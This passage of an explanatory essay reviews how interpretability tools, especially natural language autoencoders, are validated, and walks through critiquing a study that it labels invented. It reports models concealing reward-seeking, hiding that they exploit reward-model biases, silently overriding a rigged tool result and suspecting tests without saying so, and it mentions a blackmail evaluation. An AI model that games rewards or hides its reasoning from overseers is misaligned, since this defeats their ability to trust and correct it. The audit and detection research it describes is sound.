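Dingeto replaced claims with false alternatives instead. On a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, the reconstruction depended noticeably on only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims. This is probably an underestimate, since a related test recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If the claim test also caught only 28% of the claims the reconstruction depends on, the true share would still be about 7 or 8%.

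Oversight requires the stricter ability to tell a true account from a nearly true one. Denamganaï had a model write a true account of part of a conversation, then altered one or two details to produce false versions. Judges ranked the accounts using either the NLA's description or the conversation itself. The score is the share of the possible improvement over a judge given mismatched evidence, so 0% means the evidence did not help and 100% means a perfect ranking.

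| What the judge read | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| NLA description | 12% | About 25% |
| The conversation | 92–100% | 92–100% |

Finding the right conversation among others was much easier, with scores of 58–74% for Qwen using the NLA's own reconstructor. The conversation will always be a better source than an NLA for facts that it settles, so the table is not evidence against using NLAs to learn things the conversation leaves open. But it does suggest that NLA descriptions of those things may be just as imprecise.

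### Corroboration from outside the pair

Evidence that uses neither the verbalizer nor the reconstructor avoids most of these problems. In one of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' cases, Claude Opus 4.6 had to use a code tool for a sum whose answer was 491. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492, but the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 beforehand and was relying on that answer.

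They checked this with an attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate how much each SAE feature contributes to an output. The graph contained features for "ends with 91" on the original problem, before the tool call, and these contributed more to the final answer than the tool's result did.

In another case, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions referred to the user's supposed native language well before the model switched to it. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples had prompts translated into English but responses left in the original language. They later found such examples in the training data.

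The second case is particularly convincing because the NLA led to a specific prediction about files it had no part in producing. A few successes don't show how often such hypotheses are wrong, though. To find out, researchers would have to record every hypothesis before checking it.

### Editing a description to steer the model

The reconstructor also lets researchers turn an edited sentence into an intervention. They reconstruct the original description z and the edited one z′, and take the difference:

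Δ = R(z′) − R(z)

In two experiments, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then added Δ, scaled to a fraction α of the activation's length, to the model's activation. The jointly trained reconstructor supplied the edit in both. The edit can fail because the reconstructor was trained only to reproduce activations, while the edit is tested by its effect on the model's own output.

In the first experiment, Opus 4.6 had to continue the rhyme "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and usually ended the next line with "rabbit". The NLA's description at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, and added the resulting vector at the line break only. When the vector was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering succeeded about half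 the time, and some of the lines were garbled.

This fits the claim that the model plans its rhyme at the line break, but the edit might also make the model more likely to mention mice. Both new endings occur in the edited text. The vector was added several words before the ending, so later tokens had to pick up its effect through attention, and a simple boost to the next token's logit can't be the whole explanation. But those tokens could pick up "mouse" as a topic without any plan to rhyme. Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect in Opus 4.6, although it did produce "mouse" in Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier work had located the planning.

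In the second experiment, the user asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number, without mentioning the reward. The researchers took the description at the end of the formula, changed "reward" to "penalty", and added the vector at that token. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and more often than with a random vector. Its answers were always numbers.

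The second experiment is the better test because the edit adds nothing about odd numbers. A vector that merely promoted the word "penalty" would not produce 37, because the model has to combine the changed information with the rest of the prompt to reach an odd number. A wrong description is therefore less likely to succeed here than in the rhyme experiment. Success also suggests that the reconstructor uses "reward" and "penalty" with roughly their ordinary meanings, which is evidence against a code for these particular words.

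Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret the result as a change in the model's belief about what is rewarded. Šekrst and Geld accept that the state influences the choice, but note that a stored instruction or a leaning towards certain outputs could respond in the same way.

A simpler possibility is that the edit only weakened the memory of the reward, without conveying a penalty. That would also bring back odd numbers, which the user asked for and the model gives without the formula. A random vector does not control for this, because it doesn't target the reward. Replacing "reward" with a neutral word would be a useful comparison. A stronger test would reverse the experiment, with a prompt that penalises even numbers and an edit that has to make the model give them against the user's request. The original effect also depends on small details of the prompt and did not appear on Anthropic's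 public service.

Vectors from other edits are a stricter control than random vectors. In *Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought?*, Hu and Greenblatt (2026) studied models that answered competition maths problems without written working. When a description of Gemma's activation contained an apparent mistake, they edited it out and steered the model with the resulting difference vector. This corrected 11 of 65 answers, but the vector from another randomly chosen problem corrected 10. Their overall answer to the title's question is "possibly, but definitely not reliably".

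### Testing descriptions of evaluation awareness

Anthropic uses NLAs to look for signs that a model suspects it is being tested without saying so. Because this suspicion can't be observed directly, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues varied factors that should strengthen or weaken it and checked whether the NLA descriptions changed accordingly. They took descriptions at 50 random tokens of each response and counted the response as "aware" if a grader found a reference to testing in any of them.

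Two of their three comparisons vary only the input. On real coding sessions, the measure flagged 2 of 50 transcripts, both about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of these the model never mentioned being tested. When Claude rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic, the measure fell or stayed the same on all of them, though some of the differences were within the noise. In the third comparison, they steered the model towards or away from evaluation awareness with vectors made from contrasting prompts, and the measure rose or fell accordingly.

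This design separates interpretation from validation better than the steering experiments do, because the reconstructor plays no part in changing the input. The verbalizer produces the interpretation but does not affect which transcripts come from an evaluation.

The weakness is that other things change along with the input. Šekrst and Geld point out that a representation of artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would respond in the same way as a belief about being tested. The verbalizer is itself a language model, and may recognise a benchmark from what it infers about the text. One could separate these possibilities with deployment prompts that look artificial and evaluations that look natural. The researchers partly did this by including real but harmful requests, which resemble safety tests.

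The percentages do not measure how strongly the model suspects it is being tested. If each description had an independent 1% chance of containing a stray reference to testing, about 40% of responses would have at least one such reference among their 50 descriptions. On an evaluation in which the model could blackmail an engineer, the percentage was lower than the share of responses in which the model openly mentioned being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the percentages only to compare conditions.

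### An audit with a planted answer

In an audit of a deliberately misaligned model, the correct answer is known. Researchers had trained a version of Haiku 3.5 on invented documents about an Oxford study, which listed 52 biases of reward models, the systems that score a language model's responses during training. They then taught it to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so. For example, it would add chocolate to recipes because the documents said that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate.

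Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave an auditing agent different sets of tools and counted an audit as successful if the agent's report identified the root cause. Agents with an NLA could succeed without access to the training data, a result the researchers had not reliably seen with earlier tools. SAEs did not reliably help. The NLA's training text contained none of the invented documents.

The NLA did not significantly increase the number of individual quirks the agents found. It also did not help when the agents could search only the data that contained the invented documents, because they found those documents almost immediately.

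The result is useful to an auditor however the NLA achieved it. But it doesn't settle whether the information came from the activations. The verbalizer started as a copy of the misaligned model, so it had the documents in its weights and could have mentioned reward-model bias from its weights alone. NLAs trained at a later layer did not mention it, which suggests that the activation matters. A more direct check would be to run the same verbalizer on activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5. If it still mentioned the Oxford study, the information would have to come from the verbalizer.

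The grading was not completely independent either. The researchers extended an earlier rubric to give more credit for evidence from the model's internals, adjusted it until it matched their judgement of 22 reports, and then froze it. Adjusting it on reports left out of the final count would have been safer.

### Predicting what a changed prompt will do

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether these tools help with a task that has a measurable answer. Three of the four authors had also worked on NLAs. Their pipeline, CHIVE, samples 30 responses to each prompt and looks for unexpected behaviour. An agent then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, samples new responses and measures how much the behaviour changes. In one case, a model made a coding error because a function's parameters had misleading names, and the natural test was to rename them.

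A second agent had to predict the outcome of such an edit from the original transcript. Some agents could also make five calls to a tool that reads activations: an NLA, an SAE, or an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about activations. These agents predicted no better than agents that had only the transcript. The result held for two target models and three families of predicting agents, and attempts to get the agents to use the tools better did not change it.

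This test separates interpretation from validation unusually well, because the correct answer comes from running the model on the edited prompt and neither the tool nor the agent can influence it. The tools sometimes helped, as an NLA did with the misleading names, but sometimes they failed to identify what mattered or misled the agent. Their outputs usually mentioned the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, both of which the agent could already see in the transcript, but almost never identified one as the cause of the other.

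### The case for the tools

Karvonen and colleagues give several reasons why CHIVE may undervalue the tools. Most of its behaviours are simple, such as coding mistakes. Auditors more often study complicated behaviours, such as hiding the traces of a forbidden action, and these may have clearer representations. Auditors also often want to know what a model believed. Discovering that it represented its own action as concealment can be valuable even if this doesn't help predict behaviour on other prompts. Auditors can also concentrate on the few outputs that are specific and surprising, while CHIVE measures average usefulness.

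Karvonen and colleagues also point out the limits of this defence. The claim that a model thought an action was permitted is reassuring only if the model would otherwise have refrained, and that depends on what it would do under other conditions. They recommend treating causal claims from these tools as suggestive until someone tests them with an intervention. Šekrst and Geld add that this advice is hardest to follow in the most important cases, because the hidden goals and beliefs that auditors most want to detect are the hardest to check by other means.

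*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) provides the most direct positive evidence. Qwen3-8B was asked for the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer. With almost all of 32 phrasings of the question, it answered better from NLA descriptions of a few activations than from the text itself. The model's activations apparently hold information that it does not use when asked. Part of the gain may come from training the verbalizer to describe texts, so it would help to compare the verbalizer with a copy of Qwen3-8B that had the same training but read the text directly. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen3-8B from the text alone, so descriptions have less to add when a stronger model reads the text.

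Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims by adding a short final phase of training in which a judge rewarded claims that the text supported and penalised false ones. Accuracy rose substantially and little else got worse, although the descriptions became less sensitive to concepts the researchers had injected. When they used this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague.

A judge can reward only claims it can check against the text, which excludes claims about the model's reasoning. Dingeto instead proposes training the model under study to keep chosen facts readable by a linear probe. Researchers can then check the verbalizer's claims about these facts with a newly trained probe that has no connection to the verbalizer. In Pythia-160M, such a probe ranked true claims above false ones 96% of the time, compared with 82% without the extra training. When an adversary rewrote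 false descriptions to reconstruct well, the figures were 95% with the extra training and 51% without it. However, researchers have to decide in advance which facts to make readable.

It remains unclear why NLAs do so poorly on questions of cause. Bazzani and Mossing tested whether descriptions reveal that a misleading hint changed a model's answer, and neither longer training nor their improvements to the method helped. They suggest, partly because of the CHIVE results, that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. In Denamganaï's results on a similar task, however, the verbalizer left out information that the activation contained. A linear probe could detect from the activation whether a hint had caused the answer, but the NLA's descriptions never mentioned the hint.

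## Reviewing a finished study for leakage

A reviewer can't redesign a finished study, but its methods section and one or two extra measurements are often enough to show whether the interpretation stage influenced the test. The review has six steps:

1. Write the claim as one sentence that could be false.
2. List everything the researchers learned or chose, with the data, training objective and selection rule behind it.
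3. Mark whatever feeds both the interpretation and the validation.
4. Ask whether a wrong interpretation could still pass.
5. Request the cheapest test that would tell.
6. Decide how far the authors have to narrow the claim.

It helps to write down the claim before looking closely at the results, because a reviewer who starts with the results may settle on whatever claim they support.

### An invented study

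The following study is an invention, and so are all its figures. Its abstract reads:

> We find a direction that encodes sentiment in layer 12 of a language model. Moving activations along this direction turns 100% of positive reviews into negative ones, which shows that the model uses the direction to judge reviews.

The researchers took 4,000 film reviews, half of them positive, and added the words "Overall, the reviewer thought the film was" to each. The model should then prefer "good" or "bad" as the next word. At each of the model's 24 layers, they trained a linear probe for sentiment on 3,200 of the reviews, using the activation at the word "was". They picked layer 12 because its probe was the most accurate on the other 800 reviews, at 94%. Then they took the 400 positive reviews among those 800 and moved each activation along the probe's direction, w, until the probe's reading matched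 that of an average negative review. The probe classified all 400 as negative.

**The claim.** "Encodes sentiment" could mean that a probe can read sentiment from the activation, or that the model stores it there and uses it later. Joshi and colleagues use the word in both ways themselves. Their checklist for authors treats "X encodes Y" as a claim about association, but the codebook for their survey of published papers puts "encodes" in the strongest category, next to "computes". It is safer to ignore the verb and ask what result would show that the claim is wrong. For this study, a suitable sentence would be:

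> Moving the layer-12 activation along w from a value typical of positive reviews to one typical of negative reviews makes the model answer "bad" more often than moving it the same distance in a random direction.

This sentence specifies the location, the change, the comparison and the outcome, and it could easily be false. It is also weaker than the abstract's claim, since an edit can change the answer even if the model doesn't normally use w.

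**The list.** The methods section gives the following items.

| Item | Data | Objective or selection rule | Where the study uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction w | 3,200 film reviews | Predict the sentiment | Interpretation, edit and readout |
| Layer 12 | The other 800 reviews | Highest probe accuracy | Interpretation and edit |
| Size of the edit | The 400 reviews it changes | Reach the probe's average negative reading | Edit |
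| Type of text | Film reviews | Available with labels | Both stages |

A reviewer should also ask how many other prompts, probes and edits the researchers tried, because authors may leave out the versions they dropped.

Interpretation and validation use the same direction, layer and type of text, and sharing the direction is the most serious problem. If all 24 layers were equally accurate, choosing the one with the best score would overstate its accuracy by about 1.6 percentage points, or less if the layers tend to make the same mistakes. That hardly matters for an accuracy of 94%. Using the same type of text may mean that the claim holds only for film reviews.

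**Could a wrong interpretation pass?** Suppose w actually responds to words like "boring", regardless of what the reviewer thought of the film, and the model ignores w when answering. The probe would still have output "negative" 400 times, as any probe does when it is used to score edits along its own direction. The 100% in the abstract is therefore no evidence for the claim.

### A control that looks better than it is

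Authors may try to answer this objection with a random baseline. Suppose they report that random directions of the same length changed the probe's classification in only 1% of reviews. Simple geometry guarantees this large gap between 100% and 1%.

If the activation has 2,048 numbers, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.02 with w, so moving along it changes the probe's reading only about 2% as much as moving the same distance along w. Random directions therefore fail because this probe barely responds to them, and they would fail just as badly if the model didn't use w.

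A fair null has to go through the same procedure as the original experiment. The researchers could scramble the sentiment labels, train a new probe, edit along the new probe's direction, and use the new probe to score the edit. This edit would also score 100%.

### Which test to request

The best test depends on what the two stages share. In each case, the result that suggests leakage can also have a cause other than leakage, which the reviewer should rule out before rejecting the claim.

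| What the stages share | Test to request | Result that signals leakage | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformation | Refit the readout with new data and a different architecture, or use the model's output | The edit no longer registers | The new readout is poor even on unedited activations |
| Training objective | Replace the interpretation with a random or mislabelled one and repeat the whole procedure | The wrong version scores about as well | The replacement keeps the property the claim is about |
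| Data | Move to new examples and new content, with the analysis frozen | The effect mostly disappears | The claim is true, but only for the original kind of content |
| Judge | Use another model or human raters | The conclusion changes | The new judge is worse at the task |

When several tests would work, the reviewer should start with the easiest one that could overturn the claim. In the invented study, the claim is about the model's answer, so the first test is to let the model continue from the 400 edited activations and check whether it ranks "good" above "bad". This requires no training or new data. Repeating it with 100 random directions takes 40,000 runs, but each run predicts only one word. A separate probe needs a new set of labelled reviews and is worth requesting mainly if the authors also claim that the edit changes only sentiment.

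The test also needs a positive control, an edit that should succeed if any edit can. Here the researchers can replace the whole layer-12 activation with one from a negative review. If even that doesn't change the model's answer, they can't conclude anything about w from a failed edit along w, because the model may be getting the sentiment from other token positions.

### The verdict, and how other figures would change it

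Suppose the authors run all these tests. Their separate probe, a small neural network trained on hotel reviews, is 91% accurate on unedited film reviews. For each readout, the table gives the share of reviews on which its output changed from positive to negative, counting only reviews it classified correctly before the edit.

| Edit | Original probe | Separate probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
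| Along w | 100% | 82% | 9% |
| Random directions of equal length, average of 100 | 1% | 2% | 7% |
| Whole activation from a negative review | 94% | 91% | 88% |

The important comparison is between 9% and 7%. If 20 of the 100 random directions changed the model's answer at least as often as w did, the p-value is 21/101, or about 0.21, so the effect could easily be due to chance. In the positive control, replacing the whole activation usually changes the answer, so the weak result can't be explained by this location having no effect on the answer.

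The 82% figure suggests that w is related to sentiment in general, because the separate probe was trained on a different kind of text. If the second probe had also been linear and trained on film reviews, a reviewer could ask for the cosine similarity between the two probes' directions. At 0.95, the probes would be nearly identical, so the second would add little independent evidence.

The authors should therefore withdraw the claim that the model uses w to judge reviews. They can still say that sentiment is linearly readable from layer 12 at the end of these prompts, and that the edit usually changes a separate probe's sentiment prediction. They should report the 100% figure in the methods section as a check on the code.

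With other figures, the verdict would be different.

| Separate probe | Model's answer | Random directions, model's answer | Whole activation, model's answer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 71% | 7% | 88% | Moving the activation along w changes the answer on these reviews |
| 82% | 71% | 64% | 88% | Most edits of this size change the answer, so the result is not specific to w |
| 12% | 71% | 7% | 88% | The edit changes the answer, but perhaps not through sentiment. Compare it with adding a constant to the logit of "bad" |
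| 82% | 9% | 7% | 11% | The test could not have succeeded here, so it does not settle whether the model uses w |
| 12% | 9% | 7% | 88% | The original probe may have learned something peculiar to film reviews |

The LessWrong post *probing is not enough a validity audit for any probe* usefully gives different names to a failed test and a test that could not have worked. A direction is "not causally sufficient" if steering along it changes behaviour no more than matched controls do. The intervention is "ineffective" if steering never moved the model at all, which permits no causal conclusion. The controls include a random direction, one at right angles to the original, and the original direction at the wrong layer. The post also has a verdict for probes that do no better than simple surface statistics. In the invented study, a classifier that only counts words like "boring" and "superb" would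 be a good comparison. If it also reached 94%, the probe might be detecting vocabulary rather than opinion.

### How far to narrow a successful claim

Even the most favourable row of that table supports a weaker claim than the original abstract makes. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out that a successful edit can blur the difference between whether a component affects a behaviour and what the component does. In their example, suddenly silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts its singing at once, but the singing recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing had disturbed circuits further along, so its effect did not show what the region itself does.

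The same issue arises if the edit along w changes 71% of the model's answers. The direction might represent the reviewer's opinion, or only a tendency to say "bad" next. If it represents the opinion, the edit should also change the model's yes-or-no answer to "Would this reviewer recommend the film?", whereas a tendency to say "bad" should have little effect on that answer. Hu and colleagues recommend deriving such predictions in advance, including which quantities should stay the same.

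The authors also have to say where the claim applies. *FlyHack* (2026) tested explanations of a visual model whose structure follows the wiring of a real nervous system. Which circuits met its criterion depended on how the researchers represented the circuit and which trained copy of the model they used, and effect sizes depended on the intervention. It recommends stating the model family, intervention, circuit representation and trained solution for which a claim holds. In the invented study, the authors would limit the claim to this model, the end of this prompt, English film reviews and an edit to the average negative value.

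### Audits of published papers

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, examined how often researchers treat a good test score, such as faithfulness or the effect of an ablation, as proof of a causal explanation. Such a score supports the explanation only under certain assumptions, for example that a patch works only through the proposed pathway. Lin and Liu checked whether published papers stated these assumptions or offered a score instead.

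| Sample | Who judged it, and from what | Papers that put a score in place of the assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 papers | One coder, who also searched the main text | 5 clearly, 3 partly |
| 30 papers | Two people, from abstracts and basic details | 19 or 26, depending on how disagreements are settled |
| 20 of those 30 | One of the authors, from abstracts | 16 |

Only two of the ten papers kept scores and assumptions apart, and both were written to expose failures of validation. One was an early version of Canby and colleagues' causal probing study. None of the ten had a section listing its assumptions or a test that could have shown a core assumption to be false, though three included sensitivity analyses.

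Lin and Liu acknowledge that they cannot estimate how common the problem is, because they chose the ten audited papers deliberately. They describe the absence of assumption sections in all 30 papers of the larger sample as their robust finding, but the coders read only abstracts, so they would have found almost no such sections whatever the papers contained. Only the ten-paper audit provides evidence on this point.

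The coders also disagreed often. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.43 on whether a paper put a score in place of its assumptions and 0.26 on how fully the paper disclosed them. When another coder repeated the work, agreement with the settled codes fell to 0.25 and 0.08, respectively.

Lin and Liu's list of what common measurements leave untested is more useful to a reviewer than these counts.

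| Method | Usual evidence | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Change in the output | Whether the circuit is complete, and whether the effect avoids parallel or normally inactive pathways |
| SAE steering | Change in behaviour | Whether the SAE divides the activation into the model's own basic units |
| DAS | IIA | Whether training found a real alignment or created a false one |
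| Probing with ablation | Effect of the ablation | Whether the property is stored in one place, and whether the ablation removed all of it |

Only the DAS row is directly about leakage. The other gaps could remain even if the researchers kept the two stages completely separate. Lin and Liu want authors to list each assumption and either test it, show how the conclusions depend on it, or say what finding would count against it. A reviewer can ask the authors to name such a finding even when they have no time for another experiment. If they can't, the claim probably needs rewriting.

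In a larger survey, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the kind of evidence behind each. They distinguished three levels: associations, effects of interventions, and stronger claims about necessity, uniqueness or what would have happened in a particular case. About 53.5% of the claims could be read as stronger than their evidence, usually by one level, as when researchers patch some components and then write about "the circuit". The rate was about the same in abstracts (53.3%) as elsewhere (52.9%), so a shortage of space probably isn't the reason.

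Claude Opus 4.5 made the original classifications under human supervision, and people checked 43 of the 186 claims against the papers. Joshi and colleagues conclude that the true share of claims with a gap is between 47% and 54%, depending on how one treats conventional phrases. This range is too narrow. When seven models classified the same claims from the same instructions, they found a gap in 34% to 66% of them, and Claude Opus 4.5 itself found one in 42%. The models also agreed less on the strength of the wording than the standard the researchers had set in advance. A fairer summary would be between a third and two thirds.

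This survey does not measure leakage either. Its codebook grades evidence by type of method, so a high IIA counts as interventional evidence even if the alignment map could have produced it on an untrained network. Joshi and colleagues also warn against using their figures to argue that the findings themselves are unreliable. One of the papers they used for calibration made very strong claims about an algorithm, but several groups had replicated its results.

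### Objections in peer review

Neither survey examined reviewers' reports, so they don't show how often reviewers object that a method was validated with its own transformation. Peer review doesn't settle every dispute about method. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory explanations of the same behaviour in a neural network. A third paper later found that both were partly right, but that differences in method made their results impossible to compare.

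Lan and colleagues also explain that objections are hard to trace because researchers publish many of them in blog posts, forum threads and chat servers, or send them privately. Readers of the original paper may never see them. Lan and colleagues propose a shared platform where critics could attach replications and negative results to a paper at any time. They do not present a checklist as proof of quality, since a study can pass every item and still be wrong.

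Some authors do part of this review themselves. *MechRL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train agents to search for circuits, and notes that a circuit with high faithfulness might be an artefact of the reward. It therefore checks whether the circuit contains components that people had found earlier, whether removing it destroys the behaviour, and whether a random circuit of the same size does as well. The comparison with earlier work is the most independent of the three checks, because the reward played no part in finding those components. Since the agents searched for their circuit, a random circuit is too weak a baseline unless it is the best of many.

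### The authors' side

Extra controls vary in how long they take: a linear probe can be retrained quickly, but a set of randomised SAEs can take days. Authors can reasonably refuse a test whose result would not change the verdict. In the invented study, once the edit has failed to change the model's answer, a larger set of validation probes could not show that the model uses w.

Authors can also claim less. If the abstract had said only that w separates positive from negative film reviews and is worth testing further, held-out accuracy would have been enough evidence. Joshi and colleagues say their checklist is not meant to discourage exploratory work, and that a paper with narrow, clearly stated claims contributes more than one whose wording goes beyond its evidence. If an abstract makes no causal claim, a reviewer should not demand a causal experiment, but should check that the title and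 conclusion are as modest as the abstract.

Sharing can be harmless too. The benchmark by Bhalla and colleagues uses the same SAE to identify a feature and to make the edit, but it measures the edit's success from the text the model produces, so sharing the SAE does not guarantee success. Sometimes sharing makes success harder, because an SAE's reconstruction error usually makes the edited model perform worse. If the edit succeeds despite this error, the error is no reason to doubt the result.

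Finally, the test itself may be flawed. SAEs performed poorly compared with simple baselines on AxBench, a benchmark for steering language models. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that these results underrated SAEs and that SAEs can outperform such baselines. Chanin concludes that researchers should not use two of the metrics in SAEBench to evaluate SAEs at all. Authors whose claim fails a reviewer's test are entitled to ask whether a true claim would have passed. The reviewer should be able to answer with a positive control, such as the whole-activation swap in the invented study, or with a model whose correct interpretation is already known.
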